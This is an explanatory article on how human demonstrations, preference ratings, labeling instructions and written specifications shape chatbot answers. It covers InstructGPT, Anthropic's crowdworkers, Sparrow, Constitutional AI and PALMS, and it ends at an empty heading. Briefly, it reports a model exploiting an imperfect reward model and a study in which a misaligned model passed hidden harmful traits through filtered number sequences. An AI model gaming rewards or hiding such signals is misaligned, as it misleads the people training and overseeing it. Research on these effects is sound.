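# Human demonstrations and preference ratings in chatbot training, and whose answers the model learns to give

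## How a chatbot is trained, and where human judgement enters

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The company or research team that builds it, called the developer, trains it in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The result is called a base model. During post-training, the developer changes how the model responds to people. Human judgement enters most directly in this phase, when paid workers, usually contractors, write example answers and judge which of several answers is better. Research papers call these workers labelers, annotators, raters or tutors.

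About 40 labelers wrote demonstrations and rated answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later chatbots followed. A chatbot trained this way may answer questions from a very large public. Its answers might express the views of one small team and the company that instructs it, or something closer to a broad average of what people think. It is hard to settle which, for reasons that depend on what each stage of training does.

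### A base model continues text

Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in text that already exists. The training software compares the prediction with the token that really follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something that needs an answer. If requests on web pages often come in lists, another request is a good prediction of what follows a request.

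OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT in January 2022, includes a prompt, meaning the text a user supplies, that asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". The output works quite well as a continuation of a teacher's worksheet but is useless as a reply to the user.

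GPT-3 could often do better with a cleverer prompt, such as one that opened with a few requests and their answers, which made an answer the likely continuation. OpenAI therefore described its further training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. That training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, which the company considered too little to teach the model much that was new. On this account, labelers influence a chatbot's way of answering much more than its knowledge.

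### The three steps of the 2022 recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling firm, after a screening test. It gave them written labeling instructions that explained what counts as a good answer. The contractors wrote some of the prompts, and the others came from customers who had typed them into an earlier version of the model.

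| Step | What labelers supply | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An answer to each prompt | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing directly | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

A demonstration is an answer that a labeler writes or edits as an example for the model to imitate. For the Moon-landing prompt, a labeler might write that astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked around on it and came home safely. The model then trains on the prompt and the labeler's answer, token by token, much as it did on other text in pretraining. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Afterwards, when the text so far looks like a request, the most probable continuation looks like a reply.

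Labelers wrote most of the prompts for this step because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom sent it plain instructions. The figure of 12,725 also overstates the variety of the set, because labelers often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned each of these into multiple training prompts.

Demonstrations contain only good answers, so they give the model no direct information about which of two passable replies people prefer. In the second step, the fine-tuned model therefore produced several answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranked them from best to worst. Of four answers about the Moon landing, for example, one might be clear and short, another might be accurate but use words that no six-year-old knows, a third might digress into the Moon's orbit, and the last might say the astronauts landed on Mars. Each pair in the ranking counts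 as a preference comparison, a judgement that one answer is better than another. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,207 prompts with at least four answers each yield at least roughly 200,000 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most of them.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training raises the score of the answer the labeler preferred relative to the score of the other answer. Once trained, the model can score answers that no labeler has seen.

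The third step depends on that ability because no labeler takes part in it. In this step, called reinforcement learning, the model receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If an explanation of the Moon landing that mentions "lunar descent trajectory" scores lower than one that mentions a rocket, the model's vocabulary becomes simpler over many rounds. The labelers' tendency to prefer plain words is enough to cause this, without a written rule. Training a chatbot this way, to score highly on a reward model built from human judgements, is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

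A reward model only roughly approximates the labelers' judgements, so a chatbot trained to maximise its score without limit can produce text that scores well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its behaviour after supervised fine-tuning. They also mixed in some of the original pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard tests, including translation.

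After this training, InstructGPT answered the Moon-landing prompt by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back so that everyone could see them. The answer was one sentence long, although the prompt had asked for a few. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Because Ouyang and colleagues used labelers as the judges, the results show that training met the target that labelers and researchers had set, but not whether other people would have set the same target.

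### How the recipe had changed by 2026

Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that at the start of 2025 every laboratory was still using roughly this sequence: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF. During that year developers added a long stage of reinforcement learning in which software checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution. Some have dropped the reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Mellum 2 model needed none, because software could check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data.

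No such test exists for an explanation of the Moon landing to a child. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that, for open-ended requests like this one, recent work breaks quality down into explicit criteria, has a language model judge an answer on each, and combines the judgements into a score. Judgements that a model makes in place of a labeler are called AI feedback. Another way to reduce human labeling is to reuse an existing reward model, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an open one instead of collecting new human labels. The judgements that went into that reward model then indirectly influence the new chatbot.

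People still contribute to training, but as one source among several. Meta's account of a recent model, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of synthetic and human-generated examples, then training guided by a larger Meta model, then reinforcement learning that combines automatic checks, reward models and RLHF. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it still engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Automatic checks have replaced labelers most easily in mathematics and code, where opinion matters least, so labelers now have influence, directly or indirectly, mainly on open-ended questions where people disagree.

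### Three things an answer might reflect

In November 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to a suggestion to ask an AI how to run a government. In a post that Willison (2024) quoted, he wrote that people who "ask an AI" should think of it as "asking the average data labeler" on the internet. The blog post *Wisdom of the crowds, or lowest common denominator?* reproduces more of the text, including his qualification that this was true "roughly speaking (and today)". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* includes his comparison to asking "Mary from Ohio", who gets $10 and 30 minutes for some research and must follow the company's 100-page document on how to answer questions of that kind.

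With the 100-page document to follow, Mary could hold firm views on government and still write an answer that contains none of them. Without it, the remark would be about her opinions. Karpathy himself pointed out that chatbots call something "a debated question" because companies instruct labelers to use such language. The remark also describes training as imitation, which fits demonstrations better than reinforcement learning. Labelers in the InstructGPT project preferred the model after the third step to the model that had only imitated demonstrations, so the last stage evidently did more than reproduce a typical labeler's answer.

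An answer on a contested subject might therefore reflect the labelers' own views. It might also reflect the developer's instructions, which include the labeling instructions and, at some companies, a written statement of how the model should behave, called a behaviour specification. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and says that it directs post-training towards the values in that document. Or the answer might come from the text that the base model learned from, with little change from post-training.

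An example from InstructGPT suggests how a developer's instructions can shape a model's answers. Asked what happens when somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density and the pumpkin's material. The 40 contractors presumably did not think the outcome was uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned this preference. Their explanation is untested, but it shows how an instruction to labelers could become a model's habit through the ratings.

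Even before labelers and developers adjust it, a base model does not reflect a fair sample of human opinion. Its pretraining text is not sampled to be representative, as a poll is. People who write online every day contribute far more of it than people who never do, and developers then select from what they have gathered. Anthropic says it cleans and filters a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Muse Glimmer's base model spent most of its pretraining learning to match the predictions of another Meta model. These descriptions show that people made choices about the text, but not which opinions those choices favored, so a base model's leanings have to be measured.

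Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not with any broader notion of "human values". They also counted their customers as an influence, because customers' prompts largely determined what the labelers judged. They noted that the first people on the waiting list for access had been OpenAI employees.

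Ouyang and colleagues also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and checked how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. So the reward models had learned mostly what the labelers had in common, and little that was peculiar to one group. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked under instructions from the same company. Their agreement could come from opinions that most people share, opinions that this workforce shares, or OpenAI's instructions. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the instructions while keeping the labelers the same, or the reverse. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the finished model.

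## The written instructions that define a good answer

OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's labelers and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore acknowledged that they were aligning the model to the labelers' preferences and to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so by proxy to OpenAI's. They did not claim that either group was the right source of preferences.

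How closely the ratings reflect a developer's view of a good answer depends partly on how detailed its written instructions are. OpenAI gave its labelers definitions, priorities and examples, while other developers told theirs little more than to pick the better answer.

### How a preference becomes an instruction

OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but labelers needed more than those words to compare answers. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation therefore defined each one and added examples. Being helpful meant following the user's intention, which included answering the question a user meant to ask, even if they had worded it badly, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. For truthfulness, the instructions gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. It would be bad to answer that the matter is unclear,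 because the premise is false and the answer should correct it.

These aims can conflict, so OpenAI also ranked them. Labelers usually had to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. A more helpful answer could still win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to imagine a customer assistant helping them and choose the answer they would rather get from that person. This instruction probably has more influence than it seems to, because most people expect a customer assistant to be polite and avoid talking about politics. A labeler who pictures one may mark down a political opinion even though no rule mentions politics.

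When labelers were producing InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and left the harder problem of when a model should refuse for later work. Labelers graded the finished model by a different order of priorities because OpenAI had changed its instructions, and the contractors need not have changed their own opinions.

Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped this because it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text. Instead, they asked narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or contained sexual content, which a labeler can usually answer from what is on the screen. These questions do not cover everything that people mean by harm, and the researchers decided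 which parts to keep.

The instructions also changed during the project, as the researchers found passages that were confusing or inconsistent. They kept the team of labelers to about 40 people, partly to stay in close contact with them. Larger projects need more bookkeeping to keep track of changes. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, an undated guide from a company that supplies labelers to AI developers, recommends a "clarification tracker", a spreadsheet in which labelers raise unclear cases and managers record their decisions. It also advises developers to number each version of the instructions and note which version applied to each finished task. Otherwise a developer may train a model on answers that follow an abandoned rule, or penalise a labeler for something that was correct at the time. A decision about one odd case can affect many later ratings, but an outsider who reads the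 original instructions would not find it.

Instructions like these contain many small choices of taste. In Mercor's sample grading scheme, British spelling counts as a minor error if the project uses American English. The sample style guide also rejects an answer that begins "I think photosynthesis is really interesting", because the chatbot should avoid the first person. The guide warns that a model picks up the stylistic preferences people introduce when they write and rank answers. A preference about how to discuss a moral question such as abortion could reach the model in the same way.

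### Leaving the definition to labelers

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to define the qualities that labelers judge. Under a prescriptive approach, the developer gives labelers detailed guidelines and treats their disagreements as error. Under a descriptive approach, labelers decide for themselves what a word such as "helpful" means, and their disagreements may be what the researchers want to study. Kirk and colleagues class Anthropic's early work as descriptive and OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT reviewers as prescriptive, because OpenAI's guidelines gave precise instructions and examples for handling political controversy.

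*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains why Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit when it trained an early chatbot. The researchers were testing a training technique, and they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more closely checked set. In one task, crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

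When Anthropic's researchers reviewed the workers they had recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied each person's conversations were. So although Anthropic did not prescribe what "helpful" meant, it chose the small group of people who largely decided.

Anthropic did give crowdworkers one firm instruction: "lying isn't helpful", and they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. Crowdworkers still often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, which are among the easiest falsehoods to check. When Anthropic's researchers later judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Different ideas of what is helpful may explain some of the disagreement,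 but haste and hard comparisons would also lower agreement, and the figure does not separate these causes.

In *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert defined a good answer by the labeler's own preference. He based his instructions partly on the ones OpenAI had published for InstructGPT, but explained "helpful" as whatever answer "you personally find more useful". Labelers compared each pair of answers on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The scale had no middle, so a labeler who saw a tie had to choose between 4 and 5. Lambert listed a few faults to look for, such as a reply that promises to do the task and then stops. He didn't say whether usefulness, truth or avoiding harm should take priority, so the instructions allowed a labeler to choose a slightly inaccurate answer they found more useful.

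### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took nearly the opposite approach with Sparrow, a research chatbot that answered questions using web searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good behaviour into 23 short rules. Some were about content, such as not making threatening statements or offering financial advice. Others limited what the chatbot could claim to be, for example by forbidding it to pretend to have a body or claim to have "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs".

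A rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then reported whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies without reference to any particular rule. DeepMind trained one reward model on the rule judgements and others on the preferences. During reinforcement learning, software averaged Sparrow's scores across the rules, scaled that average and the preference score to be comparable, and added them together with small automatic checks on things like length. A reply that raters liked could therefore lose points for breaking a rule those raters had never seen.

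Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules made judgements more consistent. Participants held 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. About half of them tried to make it break a specific rule, and the rest tried to make it break one general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people judging each rule. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.37 when raters judged whether the chatbot had caused harm in general, and 0.53 when they judged specific harms and the researchers counted a conversation as bad if it broke any of those rules.

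Specific rules therefore made judgements more consistent, but consistency does not make the rules a better account of what people want. Two raters can agree that a sentence claims an opinion and still disagree about whether a chatbot may have opinions. DeepMind had already decided that question because it was concerned that people might rely too heavily on a machine that seems human. The general rule also caught kinds of harm that no specific rule covered, in at least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at it.

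DeepMind took most of Sparrow's harm rules from research on the risks of language models, and asked an in-house lawyer about the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. Another rule told Sparrow not to endorse conspiracy theories or "views commonly considered to be conspiracy theories". The researchers relied on Wikipedia's article on the subject for that rule, so Wikipedia's contributors had some influence on what Sparrow could endorse.

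Even the people who wrote the rules did not always agree on how to apply them. Glaese and colleagues reproduced their discussion of a conversation in which a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was female. Another replied that Sparrow had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and the first researcher then changed their mind. A rater working alone would have had to judge the conversation without that discussion.

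### One question under four sets of instructions

Suppose a user asks "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and a labeler chooses among three answers. The first begins "I think it is wrong" and describes the suffering of farm animals. The second begins "I think it is fine" and defends meat as a normal part of human diets. The third sets out the main arguments on both sides and gives no verdict.

Under OpenAI's evaluation instructions, the balanced answer looks strongest. It misleads nobody, it is what most people would expect from a customer assistant, and it shows the humility about what one knows that OpenAI asked labelers to reward. It could still lose when labelers put helpfulness first, as they did for the training data. A labeler who thinks the user wants a yes or a no might find arguments for both sides evasive and choose an answer that picks one.

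Sparrow's rule against claiming to have opinions counts against both verdicts. But a literal-minded rater might accept the first answer if it said "Eating meat is wrong" without "I think", even though it would take a side just as firmly. The raters who choose the best reply might also prefer a verdict. Software adds their preference to the rule score, so a strong enough preference could outweigh the penalty.

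With Anthropic's 2022 instructions, the result would depend much more on who did the rating. One crowdworker may think a helpful answer gives practical moral guidance, while another thinks it leaves the decision to the user. A third might consider it dishonest for a program to claim a moral opinion at all. If one prolific worker rated many such questions, the reward model could learn that person's habits.

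Lambert's instructions call for an even more personal judgment. Raters could follow them correctly and still choose different answers. A vegetarian who wants arguments for a family dinner could honestly rate the case against meat as the most useful, a farmer could choose the defence of meat, and a student with an essay to write might prefer the balanced answer.

DeepMind's results show that raters' preferences and written rules can conflict. When Glaese and colleagues trained a version of Sparrow only to produce replies that raters preferred, people liked it much more than the original chatbot, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule scores to the training reduced the violations, and raters still preferred it to the original.

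### What journalists have found in commercial instructions

Companies seldom publish the instructions they give labelers for commercial chatbots, so much of what outsiders know comes from leaks. In 2025 Business Insider obtained documents that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave to the "AI tutors" who train its chatbot Grok, and CBS News summarized the findings. xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also told them in onboarding documents that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

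Under these instructions, a tutor handling the meat question must decide whether both sides have merit. If they do, Grok should not impose an opinion. If they do not, it should say so. The documents, as the summary describes them, do not specify which debates fall into which category, but they do specify which political tendency tutors should look for. A tutor who wants to keep the job has a reason to notice that tendency more readily than its opposite. It is unclear how much of this Grok learned, because the documents show only what the company asked for.

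Meta's internal standards, which Reuters reported on in August 2025, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. Acceptable behaviour did not have to be ideal or even preferable. The document ran to more than 200 pages and allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the examples in question were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

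Those passages are weak evidence of the moral opinions of anyone at Meta. A document that sets a minimum standard has to draw a line somewhere, and a large company may approve a badly drawn one because several departments each check only their own part. But a contractor who followed the document would have marked such an answer as acceptable, whatever they privately thought of it.

### When a model applies the rules

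According to CBS News, developers write manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems then use to evaluate a chatbot's answers. Anthropic introduced an influential version of evaluation by AI in *Constitutional AI* (2022), published eight months after its researchers' work with crowdworkers. The method applied a short list of written principles, called a constitution, to the model's answers to harmful requests.

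The procedure starts with a chatbot that people have trained only to be helpful, so it often goes along with bad requests. Suppose someone asks it for a plan to rob a bank, and it supplies one. Software then prompts the model to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, and to rewrite it. After several rounds, each with another randomly drawn principle, the answer should be a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tune a base model on many such rewritten answers, much as they would on demonstrations written by people.

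Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model judges them. The judge is given the prompt, both answers and one principle, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. It must reply "A" or "B". The label records the probability the judge assigns to each letter, so it can show a confident choice or a near tie. Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

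Human comparisons still taught the reward model what was helpful, and AI feedback replaced them only for judging harm. The researchers also wrote the principles, in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way, although later experiments have asked members of the public to contribute. This method gives a labeler's own idea of harm much less direct influence and the wording of the principles more. But the word "wise" is no more precise for a model than for a person. The model judging the answers interprets it using patterns from its pretraining text and earlier human ratings, so people's opinions can enter there too and are harder to trace to anyone.

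OpenAI later trained models on the text of the rules themselves, using a method it called deliberative alignment. It described the method in December 2024 and used it for o3, which it released in 2025. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To create training examples, OpenAI gives a model a prompt along with the relevant part of its written policy and asks it to reason about how the policy applies. A judge model that also has the policy discards poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn to recall the rule and apply it without seeing the text. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers.

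No labeler writes or ranks an answer in that procedure. If a chatbot should refuse a certain request under the policy, the model learns to refuse it from the policy and from another model's interpretation of it. The people who write the rules therefore influence the model more directly than in InstructGPT, where 40 contractors might have interpreted a rule differently.

When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude itself uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. These answers and rankings correspond roughly to the demonstrations and comparisons that people supplied for InstructGPT.

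### How much people still do

Anthropic and Meta still use human judgements, but it is hard to say how much of the final training signal comes from people. Counting the ratings people make isn't enough, because a thousand careful human comparisons might affect a model more or less than a million automatic ones, depending on how the company uses them.

Staffing gives only indirect evidence. In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 people from its data annotation team, then its largest team, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). It told employees that it was reducing its number of generalist tutors. When asked for comment, the company pointed to a post in which it said it was hiring for roles across various domains. This would fit a move from general labelers to specialists, but also ordinary cost-cutting. A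 smaller team can still write the rules that a model applies millions of times.

### What the specifications say about contested questions

The documents that now guide both labelers and models address political and moral disagreement directly. When OpenAI published the first version of its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, in 2024, it planned to give it to the people who create RLHF data as a guideline. Mercor recommends it to clients as an example of a first-rate style guide. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI tells its models to be objective by default and to describe the significant positions on a disputed topic fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. On moral questions, the models should usually give context without taking a stance. But where fundamental human rights are clearly at stake, they should not present the opposing view as equally valid.

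Anthropic's 2026 constitution sets a similar standard, comparing Claude to professionals who serve the whole public. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinion on divisive issues such as abortion. If a user asks for that opinion directly, Claude may politely decline. Anthropic adds that this does not justify false balance. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike it.

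A model that follows either document would probably give the balanced answer on whether it is wrong to eat meat. A labeler who thinks the question has an obvious answer should still prefer the balanced one when rating by these rules. xAI's tutors had broadly similar instructions to avoid imposing opinions and to avoid false balance. The companies may disagree about which questions are still open. For example, someone has to decide whether the effect of immigration on wages is a matter of evidence or a dispute between legitimate views. A written rule can include examples, but the labeler or model applying it has to make that decision for every question the examples do not cover.

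## Writing demonstrations, and how the model learns from them

A labeler who writes a demonstration has to decide whatever the instructions don't specify, because the model trains on a finished answer without the reasons behind it. To answer "Is it wrong to eat meat?", the labeler must choose the opening words, pick the arguments and decide whether to end with a verdict.

### From a prompt to a finished answer

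Labelers on the InstructGPT project wrote some prompts themselves. Sometimes they could choose any task, as long as the tasks varied. At other times they wrote prompts to match uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. For customers' prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the writer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

The writer next researches the subject and writes an answer. Some OpenAI guidelines from this period appear in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021). They called for "encyclopedic" answers of 100 to 400 words. The writer started from an existing answer that might be wrong, read about the subject online and rewrote the answer, using snippets from Wikipedia where they fit. The guidelines banned the first person, anecdotes,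 feelings and contractions. A writer with strong views on meat could have shown them only by choosing which facts to include.

Someone then reviews the answer. Solaiman and Dennison checked their hired writer's work and changed answers that did not show the behaviour they wanted. They had hired a professional because the model's output was no better than the first examples, which one of the researchers had written herself.

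A labeler may also start from a model's answer. Scale AI describes a task in which a labeler compares several model answers and a person can then rewrite the preferred one for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the arguments about meat then come from the model's draft, and the labeler corrects what looks wrong. If the labeler only approves or rejects a draft, the wording is entirely the model's. The final answer can include arguments the labeler would never have thought of, and it will probably lack any that the draft omitted.

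A labeler may also approve an answer that contains something no reader could notice. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a misaligned model, one that training had made broadly harmful, to generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Number sequences are very different from answers that a labeler has read and approved, so the experiment shows only that inspecting model-written text may not be enough.

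Models now draft some training answers at Meta and Anthropic, but it is unclear from the companies' accounts from 2026 how often a person rewrites the draft, approves it or never reads it.

### How an answer becomes a training signal

Whoever wrote the demonstration, supervised fine-tuning treats it the same way. The training software measures how improbable the model found each token of the answer and adds up the results:

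loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)]

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the demonstration, p is the probability the model assigns to each one, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the logarithm is natural. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

Suppose the labeler's answer about meat begins with "People", as in "People disagree about this", and the base model gives that word a probability of 0.02. The word then adds 3.91 to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.60, it adds only 0.51, and at a probability of 1 it would add nothing. Most words in an answer add little, because grammar and the preceding words make them easy to predict. The words that add the most tend to come where the answer could have gone another way. For a contested question, that is often at the start, where the answer could have begun with "Yes", "No" or "I" instead of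 "People".

Different labelers may answer the same question differently. Suppose three of four demonstrations decline to give an opinion on meat and the fourth gives one. If the model declines with probability q, and we ignore the wording that follows, its average loss is −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q).

| Model's chance of declining | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.79 |
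| 99% | 1.16 |

If three of four demonstrations decline a request and the fourth answers it, the loss is lowest when the model declines 75% of the time. Raising that to 95% slightly reduces the loss on the three refusals but increases the loss on the answer from 1.39 to 3.00. Supervised fine-tuning therefore tends to preserve a minority response at roughly the rate it appears in the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning can exaggerate the majority.

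In practice, the model copies the demonstrations imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes (epochs) through the demonstrations. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, but they continued because people preferred the resulting answers. A setting called temperature, applied when the model generates answers, can also make likely choices even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a 75% preference that depends on a single token becomes about 83%.

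Even a model that copied the demonstrations perfectly would give each answer as often as it appears in the set the developer commissioned, and those proportions need not resemble the public's. If the instructions told all four labelers not to give a verdict, none of their demonstrations would include one, and the model wouldn't give one either.

### How few examples it takes

In PALMS, Solaiman and Dennison tested whether a very small set of demonstrations could change GPT-3's behaviour on sensitive subjects. They chose eight categories, including terrorism, health and political opinion, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. It should be nonpartisan on politics, for instance, except where human rights or the law were at stake. They then assembled 80 questions and answers, none longer than 340 words.

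Ten of the questions covered subjects the model had handled badly, and the researchers gave the writer an outline for each. The outline for "What makes a person beautiful?" included the point that beauty is subjective, and the writer's answer began with that point. The other 70 questions covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, and included "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" OpenAI's data policy prevented the researchers from publishing the answers to these 70, so outsiders cannot check what the model learned to say about housing.

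Three raters scored the model's answers to 40 new questions from 1 to 5, according to how well they matched the chosen positions. Only six of the 40 questions had a close counterpart in the training set. The fine-tuned models scored significantly better in every category, and the largest models improved most. A control model trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia improved less on automatic measures of toxicity, so good prose alone did not account for the change. After fine-tuning, GPT-3's answer to whether terrorist attacks can be justified changed from "yes" to a statement that no moral or ethical grounds could justify terrorism. But the average score for terrorism rose only from 3.26 to 3.47.

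The raters measured whether the model agreed with the researchers' positions. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that these positions came from a single cultural perspective, that of the United States, but they did not think staying silent would avoid the problem, because "lack of a position is still a position".

A model can also learn to be generally helpful from few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the rest from websites such as Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers to each other's questions. Crowdworkers compared answers from the resulting model, also called LIMA, with GPT-4's on 300 prompts, and in 43% of cases they preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference. LIMA also did better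 than a model trained on 52,000 examples that another model had generated. In separate tests, more varied questions and better answers improved a smaller model, while more data of the same kind did not necessarily help.

Votes from Stack Exchange's users might bring in a broader range of people than a team of contractors would, but Zhou and colleagues limited which answers those votes could select. They automatically discarded answers that contained "I" or "my", to match the style of an AI assistant, so even a popular answer that opened with "I think" would not have reached the model, whatever opinion followed. They gave their own 200 answers a uniform tone for the same reason.

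Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, deliberately made partisan chatbots. He fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, called LeftWingGPT, on 34,434 snippets of left-leaning text from publications such as *The Atlantic* and authors such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz. He trained another, RightWingGPT, on 31,848 right-leaning snippets from sources such as *National Review* and the economist Thomas Sowell. Both sets also included partisan answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. After two passes through the data, political orientation tests placed each model on its intended side. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, trained on material meant to integrate the two sides, scored closer to the centre. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that the partisan models' free-form policy recommendations also mostly leaned the intended way.

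These sets were hundreds of times larger than the one for PALMS and consisted largely of published prose. The results show that fine-tuning can give a chatbot a political leaning, but not how ordinary chatbots got theirs. Rozado warned against concluding that companies create such leanings deliberately, and suggested that a leaning could be an accidental result of instructions to annotators or of prevailing cultural norms.

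### How a lesson on one subject spreads

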